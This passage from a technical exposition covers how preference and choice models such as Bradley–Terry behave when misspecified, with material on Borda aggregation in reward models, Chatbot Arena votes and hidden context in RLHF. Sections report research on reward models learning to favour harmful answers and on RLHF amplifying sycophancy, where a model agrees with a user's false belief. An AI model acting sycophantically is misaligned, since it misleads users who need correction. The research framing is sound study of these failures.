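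King and Roberts (2015) argue in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix* that misspecification serious enough to make the two kinds of standard error differ has probably biased other estimates too. They recommend treating a large difference as a sign that the model needs work. This is good advice, but a small difference does not show that the model is sound. In the commute example the two standard errors differ by only 6%, even though the right weight at one gap is twice that at the other.

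In reply to Freedman, *Models as Approximations I* defends the population minimiser as worth estimating. Some flaws in a model go undetected, and analysts knowingly accept others for the sake of a simple summary. In linear regression, the minimiser is also meaningful when the true relationship isn't linear, because the fitted slope is a weighted average of the slopes between pairs of observations. Buja and colleagues concede that this interpretation may remain controversial, and add that defining a quantity doesn't settle whether it is meaningful for a given population.

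Which side is right depends on the analyst's goal. An analyst who wants to predict more choices of the same kind needs θ† and a valid standard error for it. Freedman's objection holds if the goal is to learn the person's trade-off between rent and commute, because more data only narrows the interval around a value that is wrong at both gaps.

### Plain logits fitted to the wrong noise

*Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors* (Guggisberg, 2018) measures how often such intervals contain the truth. Guggisberg simulated people choosing among two, three or five alternatives, with true coefficients of −2 and 1 on two features, and fitted a plain logit that was wrong in one of two ways. In some simulations, people differed at random in how much they liked particular alternatives. In the others, some people's choices were noisier than others'. He used nominal 80% intervals,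 so a valid interval should contain its target in 80% of runs.

These are the results for the coefficient of −2 with two alternatives and 1,000 people. The last two columns give coverage, first with the usual standard error and then with the sandwich standard error.

| What the plain logit leaves out | Population minimiser | Intervals containing −2 | Intervals containing the minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
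| Random effect, standard deviation 0.5 | −1.88 | 66% / 65% | 82% / 80% |
| Random effect, standard deviation 1 | −1.63 | 4% / 4% | 85% / 83% |
| Random effect, standard deviation 2 | −1.17 | 0% / 0% | 92% / 89% |
| Unequal noise, mild (γ = 0.5) | −1.64 | 9% / 12% | 76% / 82% |
| Unequal noise, strong (γ = 1.5) | −0.86 | 0% / 0% | 72% / 87% |

The sandwich standard error makes a real difference only in the last column, mainly under unequal noise. It barely helps the intervals contain the true coefficient, −2. More data makes coverage worse, because the intervals shrink around a different value. With a random effect of standard deviation 1, the usual interval contains −2 in 48% of runs with 100 people, 33% with 500 and 4% with 1,000.

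The trade-offs between features change at Guggisberg's minimisers, though part of the gap between −2 and −1.17 may be only a difference in scale, which would not affect trade-offs. The true ratio of the two coefficients, in absolute value, is 2. At the minimiser it is about 1.75 under the largest random effect and 1.37 under strong unequal noise. With five alternatives and strong unequal noise it is only 1.05, so an analyst would conclude that the two features matter almost equally when one matters twice as much.

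The plain logit does better at predicting choices. Under the largest random effect, with two alternatives and 1,000 people, its typical error in the choice probabilities is 2 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for a model that includes the random effect. That model is correct but harder to fit, and its 80% intervals contain −2 in only 63% of runs. Under strong unequal noise, the plain logit's typical error is about 22 points and the correct model's is 21.

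Guggisberg also proved that a misspecified logit gets the sign of a coefficient right in large samples, under conditions that he describes as easily satisfied, so an analyst can use a plain logit to test whether a coefficient is zero. He checked this by setting one true coefficient to zero and testing it at the 20% level. With two alternatives and 1,000 people, the test wrongly rejected zero in 10% of runs under the largest random effect, which is cautious, and in 21% under strong unequal noise, which is about right. The result assumes that a true coefficient exists. The person who likes the first floor best and the third floor least has no single weight per floor whose sign the analyst could recover. A later section gives the conditions under which a wrong noise distribution also preserves the ratios of the weights.

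### Where the posterior concentrates

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution over the weights and multiplies it by the likelihood to get a posterior distribution. The likelihood equals e^(−nLₙ(θ)), so the posterior density at θ relative to θ† is

[prior(θ)/prior(θ†)] × e^(−n(Lₙ(θ) − Lₙ(θ†)))

If θ has a higher expected loss than θ†, the exponent in the posterior ratio of θ to θ† falls roughly in proportion to n, so the ratio goes to zero whatever the prior odds were. Berk showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions When the Model Is Incorrect* (1966) that, under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the set of parameters that minimise the KL divergence from the truth. Bayesian estimation therefore converges to the same θ† as maximum likelihood, as long as the prior does not exclude it.

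When two parameters fit equally well on average, as the rent-only and commute-only models do in the earlier example, the posterior need not split evenly between them. The log of their posterior odds is a sum of random terms with mean zero, so its typical distance from zero grows with the number of comparisons. If each comparison typically changes it by 0.3, its standard deviation after 10,000 comparisons is 30. There is then a 92% chance that the posterior gives one of the models a probability above 95%, and random variation in the data determines which one.

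For a Bradley–Terry model with features, *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result. The best-fitting parameters are unique, and under any prior that covers the whole parameter space the posterior concentrates on them, whether or not the model is correct. The aim is to infer how much a user cares about various qualities of a text, and to use those weights to combine language models that each specialise in one quality. The log-odds of a choice are w·d/τ, where d is the difference in features between the two options, the weights w are non-negative and sum to one, and the temperature τ sets how noisy the choices are. The proof assumes that the comparisons are independent draws from one process, that the feature differences are bounded and vary in every direction, and that some w and τ > 0 attain the lowest expected loss. The last condition excludes the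 runaway weights discussed earlier.

The proof extends the earlier convexity argument for maximum likelihood. Let β be the vector w/τ, and let η > 0 be the smallest excess expected loss on the surface of a ball around the best value of β. With enough data, the posterior probability outside the ball is at most e^(−3nη/8)/Π, where Π is the prior probability of a smaller ball around the same centre. This bound shrinks exponentially in n, so a prior that puts little probability near the best value delays convergence but cannot prevent it.

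As with maximum likelihood, the limit depends on which pairs the user compares. Shen and colleagues note that the theorem assumes independent comparisons, while their experiments draw comparisons from a finite pool with shared texts. In their simulations, nominal 90% intervals contain the true values about 89% of the time after 10 or 25 comparisons. Those simulations generate choices from the assumed model and prior, so they do not test how the intervals would perform if the model were wrong.

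### Credible intervals of the wrong width

A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. When the model is correct and the sample is large, it nearly coincides with a 95% confidence interval. *The Bernstein–von Mises Theorem under Misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows that the two intervals generally differ when the model is wrong, even in large samples. In regular problems the posterior is still approximately normal and centred near the maximum likelihood estimate, but its covariance is J⁻¹/n, while the covariance of the estimate across samples is J⁻¹VJ⁻¹/n.

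For the bunched buses, V is four times J, so the posterior is half as wide as it should be, and a 95% credible interval for the rate contains θ† in only 67% of samples. For the regular buses, the posterior is twice as wide as necessary. In the commute example, it is about 5% too narrow, which is a minor problem compared with its being centered around 0.57.

Posteriors are also hard to interpret when the model is wrong. A posterior gives the probability of each parameter value, assuming that one of them is true. If the analyst knows that none is, it's unclear what a 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing. One response is to treat θ† as the quantity of interest and adjust the posterior's spread to match the sandwich covariance. This again gives a valid interval for the population minimiser, but it doesn't answer Freedman's objection.

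### When the posterior misses the best element

Berk's result holds only under certain conditions, and a posterior can behave badly without them. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) gives examples using linear regressions with many candidate features, where the model assumes equal noise everywhere. In the simulated data, each observation was equally likely to be noisy or to lie exactly on the true regression line. A simple model with few features was the best available, but as data accumulated the posterior moved towards complicated models that predicted badly. With a fixed number of features it eventually recovered, but it could keep favouring the complicated models if the number of available features grew with the sample.

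This happens because an average of bad models can have a lower log loss than any one of them. Suppose a person takes flat A half the time, and the family contains one model that gives A a probability of 90% and another that gives it 10%. Each has an expected loss of 1.20, but their average gives A 50% and has a loss of 0.69. Bayesian predictions are averages over the posterior, so a posterior spread over many poor models can have a low loss, and Bayes' rule then favours it over the best single model. Shen and colleagues' theorem fixes the number of features in advance, so it does not cover an analyst who keeps adding features as the data grow.

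Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to temper the likelihood, raising it to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying by the prior (this η, the learning rate, is unrelated to the margin in the proof above):

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × e^(−ηnLₙ(θ))

A smaller η makes the posterior respond more slowly to the data and gives the prior more influence. Their SafeBayes method chooses η from the data. For each candidate η, it goes through the observations in order and measures the expected loss when a single model drawn at random from the current posterior predicts the next observation. It then picks the η with the lowest total. A posterior that predicts well only by averaging bad models does poorly on this measure. In their experiments, when the ordinary posterior went wrong, SafeBayes chose small values of η and predicted much better.

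Tempering also changes the width of a well-behaved posterior, whose covariance becomes J⁻¹/(ηn). With one parameter, setting η = J/V makes this match the sandwich covariance, which gives η = 0.25 for the bunched buses and 0.89 for the commute example. With several parameters, a single η generally can't match it, because some weights may need wider intervals and others narrower ones. A fixed η multiplies the whole loss by a constant, which doesn't move its minimum, so the tempered posterior for the commute weight still concentrates at 0.57.

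## Fitting one score to preferences that no score can express

In the commute example, the analyst fitted a straight line to a curved utility. Dropping the features removes that problem, because each item then gets its own score, which can take any value. This is the most flexible Bradley–Terry model for a fixed list of items, but it still cannot reproduce every pattern of choices. When it can't reproduce the pattern, and the analyst compares all pairs equally often, the fit ranks the items by their average probability of winning. An item that beats every other item head to head may therefore not rank first.

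### The cycle condition

Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that item i beats item j, and let ℓᵢⱼ = ln(pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)) be the corresponding log-odds. Bradley–Terry scores fit perfectly if ℓᵢⱼ = uᵢ − uⱼ for every pair that the analyst compares. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that such scores exist exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. For three items, this means

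ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = 0

The result assumes that the comparisons link all the items and that no item is certain to win any of them.

If scores exist, the log-odds of each comparison is the difference between two scores. Around a cycle of comparisons, each score is added once and subtracted once, so the log-odds sum to zero. Conversely, suppose the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. We can give one item a score of zero and score every other item by summing the log-odds along a path of comparisons from the first item. If two paths to the same item gave different totals, going out along one and back along the other would make a cycle with a nonzero sum, which contradicts the assumption.

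If the analyst compares every pair, checking the triangles is enough. For ten flats, the triangles yield 36 independent equations (45 pairs minus nine free scores). These equations constrain the strength of the preferences as well as their direction. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A has to beat C 69% of the time. If A beats C 60% or 90% of the time instead, no scores fit, even though the majorities still rank the three items A, B, C.

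Even when preferences satisfy the condition, the fitted scores may not match the answers' true quality. Suppose judges give any answer with bullet points a bonus of 0.5 in log-odds. The bonus cancels around every cycle, so Bradley–Terry fits the preferences perfectly, but the scores include the bonus. As Xing points out, these scores reverse the true order of a pair whenever the difference in bonus outweighs the difference in quality.

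### What the loss adds up

In language-model training, each record holds a prompt, the response that won and the response that lost. Pukdee and colleagues group these records by prompt and pair, ignoring which response won, and show that the expected loss has the same form as for choices between flats:

L(u) = constant + Z · Σ w(x, {i, j}) · KL(pᵢⱼ ‖ σ(uᵢ − uⱼ))

Here w is the comparison distribution, the sum runs over prompts x and pairs of responses, and Z is a positive constant that does not affect the minimum. The probabilities and scores may differ from prompt to prompt. Errors on pairs that are never compared add nothing to the sum.

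Pukdee and colleagues checked this on synthetic data with 16 items. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry probabilities so that no scores could reproduce them, while leaving the best-fitting scores unchanged, and trained a small neural network on samples from each version. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on the altered data and from 0.24 to 0.10 on the original. The fitted probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points on the altered data, compared with 2.8 on the original. More data had brought the network close to the best-fitting scores, but those scores could not reproduce the altered probabilities.

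The same paper gives a condition on how the data arise that guarantees a perfect fit. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the winner and the loser in each record are independent draws from two distributions, p₊ and p₋. The odds that i beats j are then

[p₊(i) · p₋(j)] / [p₊(j) · p₋(i)]

and their logarithm is a difference between two scores, with uᵢ = ln(p₊(i)/p₋(i)). A response that makes up 30% of the winners and 10% of the losers gets a score of ln 3, or about 1.1. The converse is weaker. If Bradley–Terry scores fit, then some dataset with this independence has the same choice probabilities, but the actual dataset need not have it.

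A developer can satisfy the condition, for example, by taking every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one and pairing them at random. The scores then measure how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given response, so they reflect people's preferences only to the extent that the choice of models does. A developer who makes each winner by editing the loser violates the condition. Pukdee and colleagues treat strong violations as a warning that Bradley–Terry may be wrong, but they concede that independence is hard to test in data as complex as text.

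### The Borda order

Now suppose that the analyst compares every pair of m items equally often and that no scores fit. At the minimum of the loss, the slope with respect to each score is zero, so for every item i

Σ_{j≠i} pᵢⱼ = Σ_{j≠i} σ(ûᵢ − ûⱼ)

In a round-robin tournament, each item would therefore win as many matches on average under the fitted model as under the true probabilities. Let p̄ᵢ be the item's average win probability, so that the left side is (m − 1)p̄ᵢ. Adding σ(0) = 1/2 to both sides fills in the missing term j = i on the right:

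(m − 1)p̄ᵢ + 1/2 = f(ûᵢ), where f(t) = Σⱼ σ(t − ûⱼ)

Because f is strictly increasing and the same for every item, one item has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher average win probability.

Social choice theorists call this the Borda order, after Jean-Charles de Borda, whose 18th-century voting rule gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation for the fitted wins back to Zermelo. Zermelo, Bradley and Terry, and Ford all derived it assuming that the data follow the model. The proof doesn't depend on that assumption, so the order holds for any choice probabilities that give finite scores.

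The fitted ranking depends on how the analyst picks the pairs. If the analyst draws the two items independently from some distribution, the fit ranks items by their average win probability against opponents from that distribution. If chess organisers pair players of similar strength, stronger players face stronger opponents. The same score then implies different win rates for different players, so the fitted order can differ from the order of win rates.

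### A winner that comes second

Xing gives an example with three items, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Judges favour the better item in every pair, but some differences are harder to see than others. The log-odds are ε for A over both B and C, and 5ε for B over C, where ε is small. This could happen if B and C are flats in the same building and B is plainly nicer, while A is across town and hard to compare with either.

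Around the triangle, the log-odds sum to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so no scores fit. To find the best ones, set C's score to zero and call the other two a and b. For small t, σ(t) is approximately 1/2 + t/4, which turns the first-order conditions for A and B into linear equations:

(ε − (a − b)) + (ε − a) = 0

−(ε − (a − b)) + (5ε − b) = 0

The solution is a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3, so B outranks A even though A wins most of its comparisons with both B and C.

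The fit removes the triangle's surplus of 5ε evenly, changing each pair's log-odds by 5ε/3, so A's lead of ε over B becomes a deficit of 2ε/3. Xing shows that, near even odds, the fit is always a weighted least-squares projection of the log-odds onto differences between scores, with the comparison frequencies as weights. The fit therefore changes the log-odds more for pairs that are rarely compared. If more than half of the comparisons are between A and B, and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs, the fit puts A first.

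The reversal also occurs at larger log-odds. With ε = 0.4, A beats each of the others 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. The average win probabilities are 60% for A, 64% for B and 26% for C.

Xing attributes such patterns to limited attention. In this model, the log-odds of a choice are the true difference in reward multiplied by an attention factor, which can vary from pair to pair, plus a default towards one of the two items. A nearly even split can mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way the judges missed. Bradley–Terry fits a small difference in reward in both cases. This matters most for answers with subtle errors, which judges find hard to check.

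A richer model can fit the data and still leave the rewards undetermined. If each pair has its own attention factor and there are no defaults, any rewards that agree with the majority on every pair can reproduce the data perfectly. The comparisons then determine the order A, B, C, which is correct here, but not the size of the differences. If each pair may also have its own default, any rewards can reproduce the data, so the comparisons no longer determine even the order.

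### Judges who disagree

Pooling the answers of people who disagree can have the same effect, even if none of them makes a mistake. Suppose 60% of judges rank three chatbot answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. In the pooled data, A beats each of the others 60% of the time, while B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C. The average win probabilities are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C, so the fit puts B first, even though 60% of the judges rank A first.

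The fitted probabilities are wrong in the same direction in both examples.

| Comparison | Limited attention (ε = 0.4), true / fitted | Pooled judges, true / fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% / 47% | 60% / 42% |
| A over C | 60% / 73% | 60% / 78% |
| B over C | 88% / 75% | 100% / 82% |

Further training can magnify a small difference in score. Developers typically train a language model to raise the fitted reward r while staying close to its original version. In the ideal solution, the new probability of each response is proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where β sets how hard the training pushes. The pooled fit puts B only 0.30 above A. With β = 10, a model that originally gave the two answers equally often would end up giving B about 21 times as often as A. (Direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model, keeps the same link between choices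 and rewards.)

The result also depends on which answers are in the comparison set. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. If the set contains C and four nearly identical versions of A, and the judges are indifferent among those versions, the average win probability is 54% for each version of A and 52% for B, so A comes first again. This problem can arise in practice because language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that have many close neighbors, but it requires the developer to decide how to measure similarity.

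### Hidden context and average utility

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat pooling judges as one case of a more general problem. They define "hidden context" as anything that influences the judges' answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as a judge's identity or the instructions a judge received. They prove that Bradley–Terry fitting aggregates over hidden context by the Borda rule. The fitting method they analyze includes a penalty on squared scores, which does not change the order.

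Like ranking items by average utility, the Borda rule averages across contexts, but it first replaces each utility with its percentile among all the items in that context. It therefore reflects where an item stands in a person's ranking, but not how strongly the person prefers one item to another.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that reading about it lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 units for the other 20%. The average user gains 1.2 units, but the answer that mentions the grant wins only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it lower than the answer that leaves it out.

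The two orders agree whenever people's deviations from the average utility are independent across items and follow the same distribution for every item, with mild restrictions on its shape. The Pell Grant breaks this condition because opinions on it vary far more than opinions on most other advice.

No algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for judges who always choose the option they prefer, and Halpern and colleagues explain that the problem remains when choices are noisy. For example, suppose that each judge follows the logistic rule. If every judge is indifferent between two answers, the judges split evenly, and the average difference in utility is zero. If instead 20% of judges prefer the first answer by 4 units and 80% prefer the second by 0.49, they still split evenly, but the first answer is better by 0.41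 units on average.

The Borda rule also gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences. In the 60–40 example, the majority could claim to prefer C to B. The average win probabilities would then be 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C, so A, the majority's favourite, would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for effects of hidden context in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which judges compared some pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested all three on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response above a safe one on 52% of prompts, the harmlessness model on 4% and the combined model on 25%. The combined model had no information about which instruction a judge had followed, so its scores reflected a compromise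 that neither group of judges had been asked to make.

The proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a spread of utilities for each response instead of a single score. A wide spread indicates that hidden context matters. In one version, scoring responses by the low end of the spread cut the harmful choices to 13%, while accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%. This cautious rule helps avoid harmful answers, but it could also penalise the Pell Grant information, whose value varies widely between users.

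### Alternatives to a single pooled score

A developer can instead fit several scores. *MiCRo* (2025) models the judges as a mixture of subpopulations, each with its own Bradley–Terry rewards, and weights the subpopulations according to the prompt. In the 60–40 example, such a model could in principle represent both groups exactly. The developer would still have to decide which group's rewards to use for a given user, or how to combine them.

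*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) models judges as sharing a single reward but differing in how rationally they follow it. This is appropriate if some judges are just more careless than others, but it doesn't help if they want different things.

Another option is to collect more information from each judge. With one comparison per judge, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split into two opposed camps. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per judge can be enough to identify the distribution of preferences in some models where utility is linear in known features. The developer can then choose any rule for combining those preferences, including one that favours answers with broad appeal.

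Response times can show how strongly a judge feels. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary and then chooses. In this model, strong preferences lead to quick decisions. The choices alone, without the times, follow Bradley–Terry. The method assumes all judges share the same boundary. A naturally cautious judge would break this assumption and could look like one with weak preferences.

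Xing found evidence for the underlying idea in an experiment where 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, while the response time carried a little (0.035 bits). The task had a correct answer, so the experiment does not show that response times are equally informative about preferences.

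Developers can also change the rule for combining judgments. Many take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. The fit then ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in majority votes, which puts A first in the 60–40 example. Nash learning from human feedback uses no scores and searches for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival policy. In this example, that policy would always give answer A. If three answers beat one another in a symmetrical cycle, it would give each a third of the time.

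Halpern and colleagues compare these rules by how much average utility they can lose in the worst case. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each judge follows the logistic rule with the utility difference multiplied by η, so a higher η means less noise. For large η, the best policy can have about η times the average utility of the Borda winner. The worst-case ratio might be larger, but it is at most a constant multiple of η². Any rule that uses one comparison per judge can lose a factor of about η/2, and Nash learning loses no more than that. These worst-case results do not show that Nash learning does better on typical data.

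### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Xing tested whether real comparisons violate the cycle condition, using 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The items were the 64 models themselves. After dropping ties and keeping only pairs with at least 100 remaining votes, Xing had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes in one connected network. Scores can account for 31 of the 74 log-odds, which leaves 43 independent cycles.

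Xing split the observed log-odds into the part that scores can express and a cyclic remainder. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total, measured in squared log-odds weighted by the number of votes. Some remainder would appear by chance even if Bradley–Terry were true, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets from the fitted model with the same number of votes per pair. The simulated datasets had an average cyclic share of 2.5%, and only 0.8% had a share as large as the real one (p = 0.008). The votes are therefore unlikely to have been generated by any set of scores.

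The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed frequencies (a fair coin flip carries one bit). Part of this loss is sampling noise, and Xing's rough correction reduces it to 0.0013 bits. Near even odds, a loss of 0.0013 bits means a typical error of about two percentage points in a win probability. An error of that size could reorder models with nearly equal scores but is unlikely to move a model far up or down the ranking.

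The finding holds if the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 or 200. It weakens to p = 0.06 if ties count as half a win for each side, and it is no longer significant if the analysis includes pairs with few votes. No single cycle stands out, so the evidence comes from all the cycles taken together. The data also combine votes from many people on many prompts, and the website chose which models to compare. Disagreement between voters could therefore produce the same pattern as limited attention.

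The test covers average performance across prompts, but a reward model scores individual responses to a single prompt, where hidden context may have a larger or smaller effect than on a leaderboard.

### When the average preference points the wrong way

A misspecified fit can also be wrong about whole groups of responses. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study when a reward model learns to score responses that agree with a user's false belief higher than responses that correct it. They take the log-odds that judges prefer the agreeing response to the correcting one, averaged over all such pairs. If Bradley–Terry is correct, this average equals the difference between the two groups' mean rewards, so a developer can tell from its sign which group the reward model will score higher on average.

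In one counterexample, the average log-odds and the average difference in the best-fitting reward have opposite signs. Responses a and b agree with the user, and c and d correct the user. The average log-odds are 0.32 in favour of agreement, but the best-fitting reward is 0.07 lower on average for the agreeing responses. This happens because the preferences form a cycle, in which b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% of the time, and c beats b 64% of the time. The comparison of b with d contributes a log-odds of 3.9, which makes the average positive. The fit cannot give b such a large lead over d, because d beats c almost as decisively and c beats b.

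Here the error happens to work against sycophancy. Swapping the labels of the two groups reverses both signs, so judges who prefer correction on average can just as easily produce a reward that favours agreement.

Shapira and colleagues also prove that the sign is correct if the fitted probabilities are accurate enough. Suppose all true and fitted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the average error in the fitted ones is e. The reward favours agreement whenever the average log-odds exceed e/(δ(1 − δ)). For average log-odds of 0.32, this allows an average error of about five percentage points if δ is 0.2, but only about 0.6 points if δ is 0.02, as in the counterexample. The guarantee is therefore weak when judges are nearly unanimous about some pairs.

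### A compromise or a mistake

Whether the Borda order is a mistake depends on who made the choices, which pooled comparisons do not show. In the attention example, A beats each of B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. Those win probabilities could come from one inattentive person who would choose A on reflection, or from a population of judges who never err, of whom 60% rank A first, 40% rank it last, and 88% in each group prefer B to C.

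Putting B first is wrong for the single person but a reasonable compromise for the population, since 40% of the judges rank A last and only 7% rank B last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable responses over those with narrower but stronger support. Critics of the rule reply that this rewards blandness.

Borda is defensible as a deliberate choice of voting rule, but harder to defend as a side effect of fitting a reward model, because the developer may not know that a vote is taking place and the number of paraphrases in the comparison set can change the outcome. Recording which judge made each comparison, and asking each judge for several, would help distinguish inattention from disagreement among judges.

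Even when the Borda order is a fair compromise, the scores may not describe anyone's values. In the 60–40 example, the fitted scores rank the answers B, A, C, an order no judge holds.

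## A wrong noise distribution

Suppose now that one person makes all the choices and has a utility function in the class the analyst fits. The analyst's only mistake is using a logistic link function when the person's errors follow a different distribution. The fit then does not recover the scale of the utility function, but it may still recover the right trade-offs between features, depending mostly on which comparisons the analyst chose.

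### The lost scale

We describe each comparison by what the first flat saves over the second, d = (rent saved in hundreds of euros, commute saved in tens of minutes). Let the true weights be θ* = (2, 1), which makes ten minutes worth €50 a month. The person takes the first flat with probability F(θ*·d), where F is the true link function. F never falls as the utility difference grows, and F(−t) = 1 − F(t), so the order in which the flats appear makes no difference.

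An extreme case of the scale problem described at the start is a person who takes the better flat 90% of the time whatever the stakes, perhaps because one answer in ten is a slip. Someone with weights (20, 10) and the same error rate would make the same choices, so the choices contain no information about scale. Duan and Li (1991) conclude in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression* that with an unknown link an analyst can learn at most the direction of the weights, meaning the ratios between them.

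A logit fit still returns a scale, which varies with the noise. Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, simulated samples of 3,000 choices that depended on two independent, normally distributed features, each with a true weight of 1. He varied the shape of the noise but not its variance. The average fitted weight was 1.00 with logistic noise, 0.96 with normal noise and 0.84 with noise that took only two values. The average effect of a feature on the choice probability barely changed (0.128, 0.126 and 0.121), and Cramer concluded that the substantive results of logit analyses are quite robust. But his two features had the same weight and the same distribution, so by symmetry the fit had to weight them equally under any noise, and the simulation couldn't reveal an error in the trade-off between them.

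Losing the scale does little harm when the analyst only wants to advise this person, because rescaled weights still correctly rank all the flats and all gambles over them.

### When the trade-offs survive

Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, gave conditions under which a discrete choice model with the wrong noise distribution still recovers the weights up to a common factor. Brillinger had already proved a similar result for least squares with normally distributed features. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, extended it to any estimator that minimises a convex loss, with a completely arbitrary true link. They require three things:

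1. The loss ℓ(θ·d; y) is convex in the index θ·d.
2. The expected loss has a proper minimiser, which rules out runaway weights.
3. For every θ, the average of θ·d among comparisons with the same true utility difference is a linear function of that difference.

In a choice model, the third condition simplifies to E[θ·d | θ*·d] = k θ*·d, for some number k that depends on θ. There is no constant term if each pair is equally likely to appear in either order.

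The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. For any candidate weights θ,

L(θ) = E[ E[ ℓ(θ·d; y) | θ*·d, y ] ]

≥ E[ ℓ( E[θ·d | θ*·d, y]; y ) ]

= E[ ℓ( E[θ·d | θ*·d]; y ) ]

= E[ ℓ(k θ*·d; y) ] = L(kθ*)

The first line splits the average into groups of comparisons with the same true utility difference and answer. The second line applies Jensen's inequality within each group. The third drops y from the inner average because the answer depends on the features only through the true utility difference θ*·d, so y is independent of the features once θ*·d is fixed. The last line uses the linearity condition.

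So for any weights θ, some multiple kθ* of the true weights has an expected loss at least as low. Because the logistic loss is strictly convex, the loss of kθ* is strictly lower unless θ·d equals kθ*·d in every comparison. If the features vary in every direction, the minimiser must therefore be a multiple of θ*. The multiple is positive if the person takes the better flat more than half the time, since the expected loss then falls as k rises from zero.

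The noise affects only the multiple. Suppose the analyst draws the rent and commute differences independently from a standard normal distribution and shows them to the person who errs 10% of the time. The logit fit converges to about (2.06, 1.03). With a 1% error rate, it converges to about (7.9, 4.0). Both fits give the correct value of €50 for ten minutes.

Guggisberg's result on signs, described earlier, does not give these ratios. Li and Duan's conditions also help with hypothesis tests. If the features have an elliptical distribution, the usual test of whether a weight is zero becomes valid in large samples after the analyst rescales the test statistic by a single factor.

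### Which comparisons qualify

The linearity condition holds for every possible θ* if the features have an elliptical distribution, one whose density is constant along ellipses (or ellipsoids). The normal distribution is the best-known example, and a uniform distribution over a disc is another. This follows from symmetry, as in the proof in *Estimation of the Directions for Unknown Parameters in Semiparametric Models* (2023). If we rescale the features so that the ellipses become circles, then rotate them so that one axis points along the true weights, the distribution is symmetric about that axis. The other coordinates therefore average to zero at each value along it.

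If the features are elliptically distributed, the analyst doesn't need a choice model. *Score estimation in the monotone single index model* (2017) notes that an ordinary linear regression of the answers (coded 0 or 1) on the features recovers the direction, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Real features rarely have an elliptical distribution. Having a lift is a yes-or-no feature, rooms come in whole numbers, and a model with both rent and rent squared always violates the condition. According to Cramer, Ruud admitted that his result rests on an assumption "too restrictive to be generally applicable". That assessment is fair for data on what people bought or where they moved, but an analyst who writes the questions can choose how the features are distributed. The analyst could draw the differences in rent and commute from a normal distribution instead of the usual short list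 of round values.

When the condition fails, Duan and Li bound how far a least-squares fit can turn away from the true direction:

sin²(angle) ≤ [ν/(1 − ν)] × [(1 − R²)/R²]

Here R² is the share of the variation in the answers that the regression explains. ν is the largest share, across all combinations of features, of a combination's variance that comes from the curved part of its relation to the true utility difference. For given weights, ν depends only on the questions, so an analyst can calculate it for a planned set of questions before anyone answers them.

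In the paper's example, two features are spread uniformly over a square, with true weights in the ratio 3 to 1. If the link never decreases, the direction of the fitted weights can be up to 12.5 degrees off. The worst case is a person who flips a coin unless the utility difference exceeds half its largest possible value, and then chooses steadily more reliably as the difference grows. Applying the paper's formulas to this person gives fitted weights in the ratio 5 to 3, so the less important feature looks almost twice as important as it is. This worst-case bias exceeds the typical sampling error with more than about a dozen observations. Most links would cause less bias.

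### A perfect fit with the wrong trade-off

Suppose the person again has weights (2, 1) and errs 10% of the time, and the analyst asks only two questions, equally often. In one, the first flat is €100 cheaper and the commutes are equal, so d = (1, 0). In the other, the rents are equal and the first flat is ten minutes closer to work, so d = (0, 1).

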